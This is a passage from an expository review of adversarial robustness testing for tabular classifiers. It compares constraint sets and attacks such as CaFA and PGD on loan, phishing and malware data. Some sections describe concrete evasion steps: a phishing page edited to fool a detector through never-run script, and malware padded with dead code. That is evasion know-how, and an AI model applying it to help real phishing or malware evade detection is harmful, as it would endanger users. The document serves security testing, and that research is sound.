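In an invented example, a tester attacks 200 defaulted loans that the model classified correctly. For 60 of them, some possible loan within the attacker's limit fools the model. For another 80, only impossible loans within that limit do.

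| Constraint set | Successes with possible loans | Successes with impossible loans | Reported joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 0 | 30% |
| Instalment formula missing | 60 | 80 | 70% |
| Outdated cap of 35,000 included | 35 | 0 | 17.5% |
| Both errors | 35 | 25 | 30% |

With both errors, the reported rate happens to be correct, although 25 of the 60 successes are loans that could not exist.

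On the bank data, the CaFA attack produced valid, misclassified rows for about 78% of clients when the constraint set had an F1 of 13%, and for about 30% when the F1 was 80%. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who developed CaFA, take this drop as a sign of how much harder good constraints make an attack. That probably explains part of it, but the stricter set also rejects more than a tenth of genuine rows, so some of the drop may come from false constraints. The true success rate could therefore be above 30%, or it could be below 30% because the set still misses a quarter of the deliberate violations.

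For a security test, a missing constraint is usually the safer mistake because it leads to an overestimate of the danger. This holds only if the attack searches well, since a weak attack can fail even under loose constraints and make the model look safe.

### Do constraints protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images. Their main evidence is that enforcing the learned clauses restored up to 34% of a phishing classifier's accuracy under attack.

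The experiment first ran PGD, the standard image attack, and then used a solver to change each invalid row to satisfy the clauses. The solver could change at most 20% of the features, which is two of the ten in the phishing table. Rows that were still invalid, about 40% of those in the phishing table, counted as correctly classified.

Ben-Tov and colleagues summarize the earlier result as 60% of rows being valid and 60% being both valid and misclassified. On that reading, every row that the solver repaired still fooled the model, and the accuracy gain came from rows that it couldn't repair. However, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the model classified many repaired rows correctly when PGD ran for only a few steps. A solver's failure with two free features doesn't prove that no valid adversarial row exists. Another attack in the same paper, CSP, changes one influential feature at a time,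 and the solver could repair nearly all of its rows.

CaFA then did better on the phishing table under clauses of the same type. The table compares results for that data, in percent.

| Attack | Valid | Valid and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| CSP, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Their PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 89.4 | 32.4 |
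| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 100.0 | 67.1 |
| CaFA | 100.0 | 87.6 |

CaFA also succeeded on 87.8% of bank clients and 83.2% of people in the Adult dataset when constrained by clauses. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this to step sizes suited to each feature's range and a projection step designed to change as few features as possible.

The two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Sheatsley and colleagues had published no code, and the rebuilt version of their attack gave 32.4%, compared with the 60.0% they had reported. The two groups used different algorithms to bin numbers and trained different networks, one with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and the other with five layers of 128. CaFA's solver could free at most half of the features. Sheatsley and colleagues also required each altered row to stay within the feature ranges seen in its own class, to preserve the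 attack's purpose, and CaFA's description includes no such rule.

Even so, CaFA's result is strong evidence that clauses of this kind don't protect a model. Although a failed attack can't show that valid adversarial rows are rare, one effective attack is enough to show that they are common.

A weaker version of the original claim still holds. Adding constraints never makes a model easier to attack in principle, because each one can only shrink the set of rows available to an attacker who searches exhaustively. How much protection they add depends on the constraints. Under the stricter denial constraints, CaFA's joint rate on the same phishing table was 58.5%. Neither paper's clause experiments show how much the real rules of web pages protect a model, because the clauses are so permissive that some of the 87.6% may be pages nobody could build.

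### From a valid row to a real object

Later work sometimes assumes that satisfying mined constraints makes a row valid. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used CaFA on the same three tables to test classifiers that compare each input with the training examples, and wrote that CaFA "ensures input validity". CaFA enforces types and ranges, but its solver sometimes fails to satisfy the mined constraints, and a row that satisfies them can still be impossible.

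Even a perfectly sound constraint set would leave a gap. It would guarantee that some real object produces the row, but perhaps not one that this attacker could make. An applicant can't acquire another borrower's credit history, although a row with that history is possible. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore put four conditions on the altered object itself. They applied them to Android malware, and the same conditions fit a phishing page:

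| Condition | Question for a phishing page | How the Android attack met it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which parts of the page and its address can the attacker add, remove or edit? | It only added code, copied from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | Does the page still steal passwords? | The added code sat behind a condition that is always false, so it never ran |
| Plausibility | Would a visitor still trust the page? | The code came from real apps, and each addition could bring at most one new permission |
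| Robustness to preprocessing | Does the change survive any cleaning before the model reads the page? | The false condition was hard for code analysis to recognize, so an automatic clean-up would not remove the code |

The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that its tools could modify without an error.

Pierazzi and colleagues call this set of conditions Γ and write Γ ⊢ Ω, meaning that the conditions on objects (Γ) determine those on rows (Ω). Some conditions in Γ have no equivalent in Ω. For example, no column in the phishing table records whether visitors still trust the page.

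Changing an object also tends to change features that the attacker didn't intend to change. If δ is the intended change to the row x, the new object z′ actually gives

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η holds the side effects. Take a page with ten links, of which four are empty, three lead to other sites and three stay on the site. An attack asks for 40% external links, up from 30%, with empty links still at 40%. If the attacker adds two external links, the shares become 5 of 12 and 4 of 12, or 41.7% and 33.3%. The side effects are +1.7 and −6.7 percentage points, and the model might classify that row differently.

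The attacker can still produce the exact row, either by redirecting one internal link to another site or by adding three external and two empty links, so that external and empty links each make up 6 of the 15 links. Finding such changes requires a search among real pages, which no check of the row performs.

### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn altered rows back into web pages. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, and computed each page's features. Each attack then produced a target row, and the researchers edited the page's address and code by hand to try to match it. They recorded whether they could build the page and whether it evaded their own detector.

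The recipe for one page was to lengthen the address from 112 to 113 characters, reduce its digits from 15 to 14, and make the code use a certain email function. The researchers put that function inside a piece of script that never runs. The page looked the same, still worked and passed as legitimate.

The best version of the attack produced evasive versions of six of the 11 pages (about 55%). Mined denial constraints gave no improvement over an attack that only kept types correct and changed few features, partly because the mined set lacked the finer rules between shares of links. Plain PGD and PGD with Valiant's clauses both did worse than CaFA.

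Eleven pages are too few to reliably detect a small benefit from the constraints. A 95% confidence interval for six successes out of 11 runs from about 23% to 83%. The phishing data came without a program for computing the features, so the researchers wrote their own. If it differs from the original, some pages may evade their detector for that reason alone.

The email function also shows why the condition on preprocessing matters. If a detector removed unused script before computing the features, it would undo that change, and the page might no longer evade detection. The trial doesn't test this, but it is much closer to a real attack than a validity rate is.

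### Constraints as a necessary test

A common defence of constraint sets is that they were only meant as a first test. The tester can discard a row that fails because it is impossible, but a row that passes needs further proof. Pierazzi and colleagues formalise this idea by proving that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on the row exists under Ω. This holds because if the attacker can make an object that fools the model, and every such object gives a row that satisfies Ω, then that row is itself a successful attack.

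The argument needs Ω to be complete. A converse has also been proved, but it needs a much stronger assumption. An attack on the row guarantees an attack on the object if, for every change that Ω allows, the attacker can make an object with exactly that change. Images come close to meeting this condition, since an attacker can set each pixel separately, but web pages with linked features do not.

Mined constraints fall short of completeness, so a failed check doesn't prove that a row is impossible. Suppose an attack returns 1,000 altered bank rows, half of them possible, and the rates measured by Ben-Tov and colleagues apply to them:

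| Constraint set | Rows accepted | Share of these that are possible | Rows rejected | Share of these that are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,000 clauses | 956 | 52% | 44 | 10% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 566 | 78% | 434 | 13% |
| 3.5 million formulas | 72 | 100% | 928 | 46% |

The clauses reject few possible rows, but they are almost useless as a test because they raise the share of possible rows only from 50% to 52%. The largest set accepts only possible rows in this calculation, but nearly half of the rows it rejects are also possible.

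Error rates on attacks may be worse than the completeness estimates. Those estimates use ordinary rows, but attackers have a reason to make objects unlike any in the table, such as a page with an unusual mix of links. A domain can also change after someone writes the rules, as when a lender adds a new loan term. The estimates miss every wrong change constraint, because an unaltered row can't break one.

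The defence also applies only when constraints are used as a check. Attacks such as CaFA use them to choose the row as well, by projecting a misclassified row onto the constraints. In the phishing trial, some projected rows still broke the real rules of web pages, and Ben-Tov and colleagues write that this harmed realizability. Projecting onto a false constraint can replace a row that the attacker could build with one that the attacker can't. A tester who doubts a mined constraint can run the attack with and without it, then try to build the objects that only that constraint rules out.
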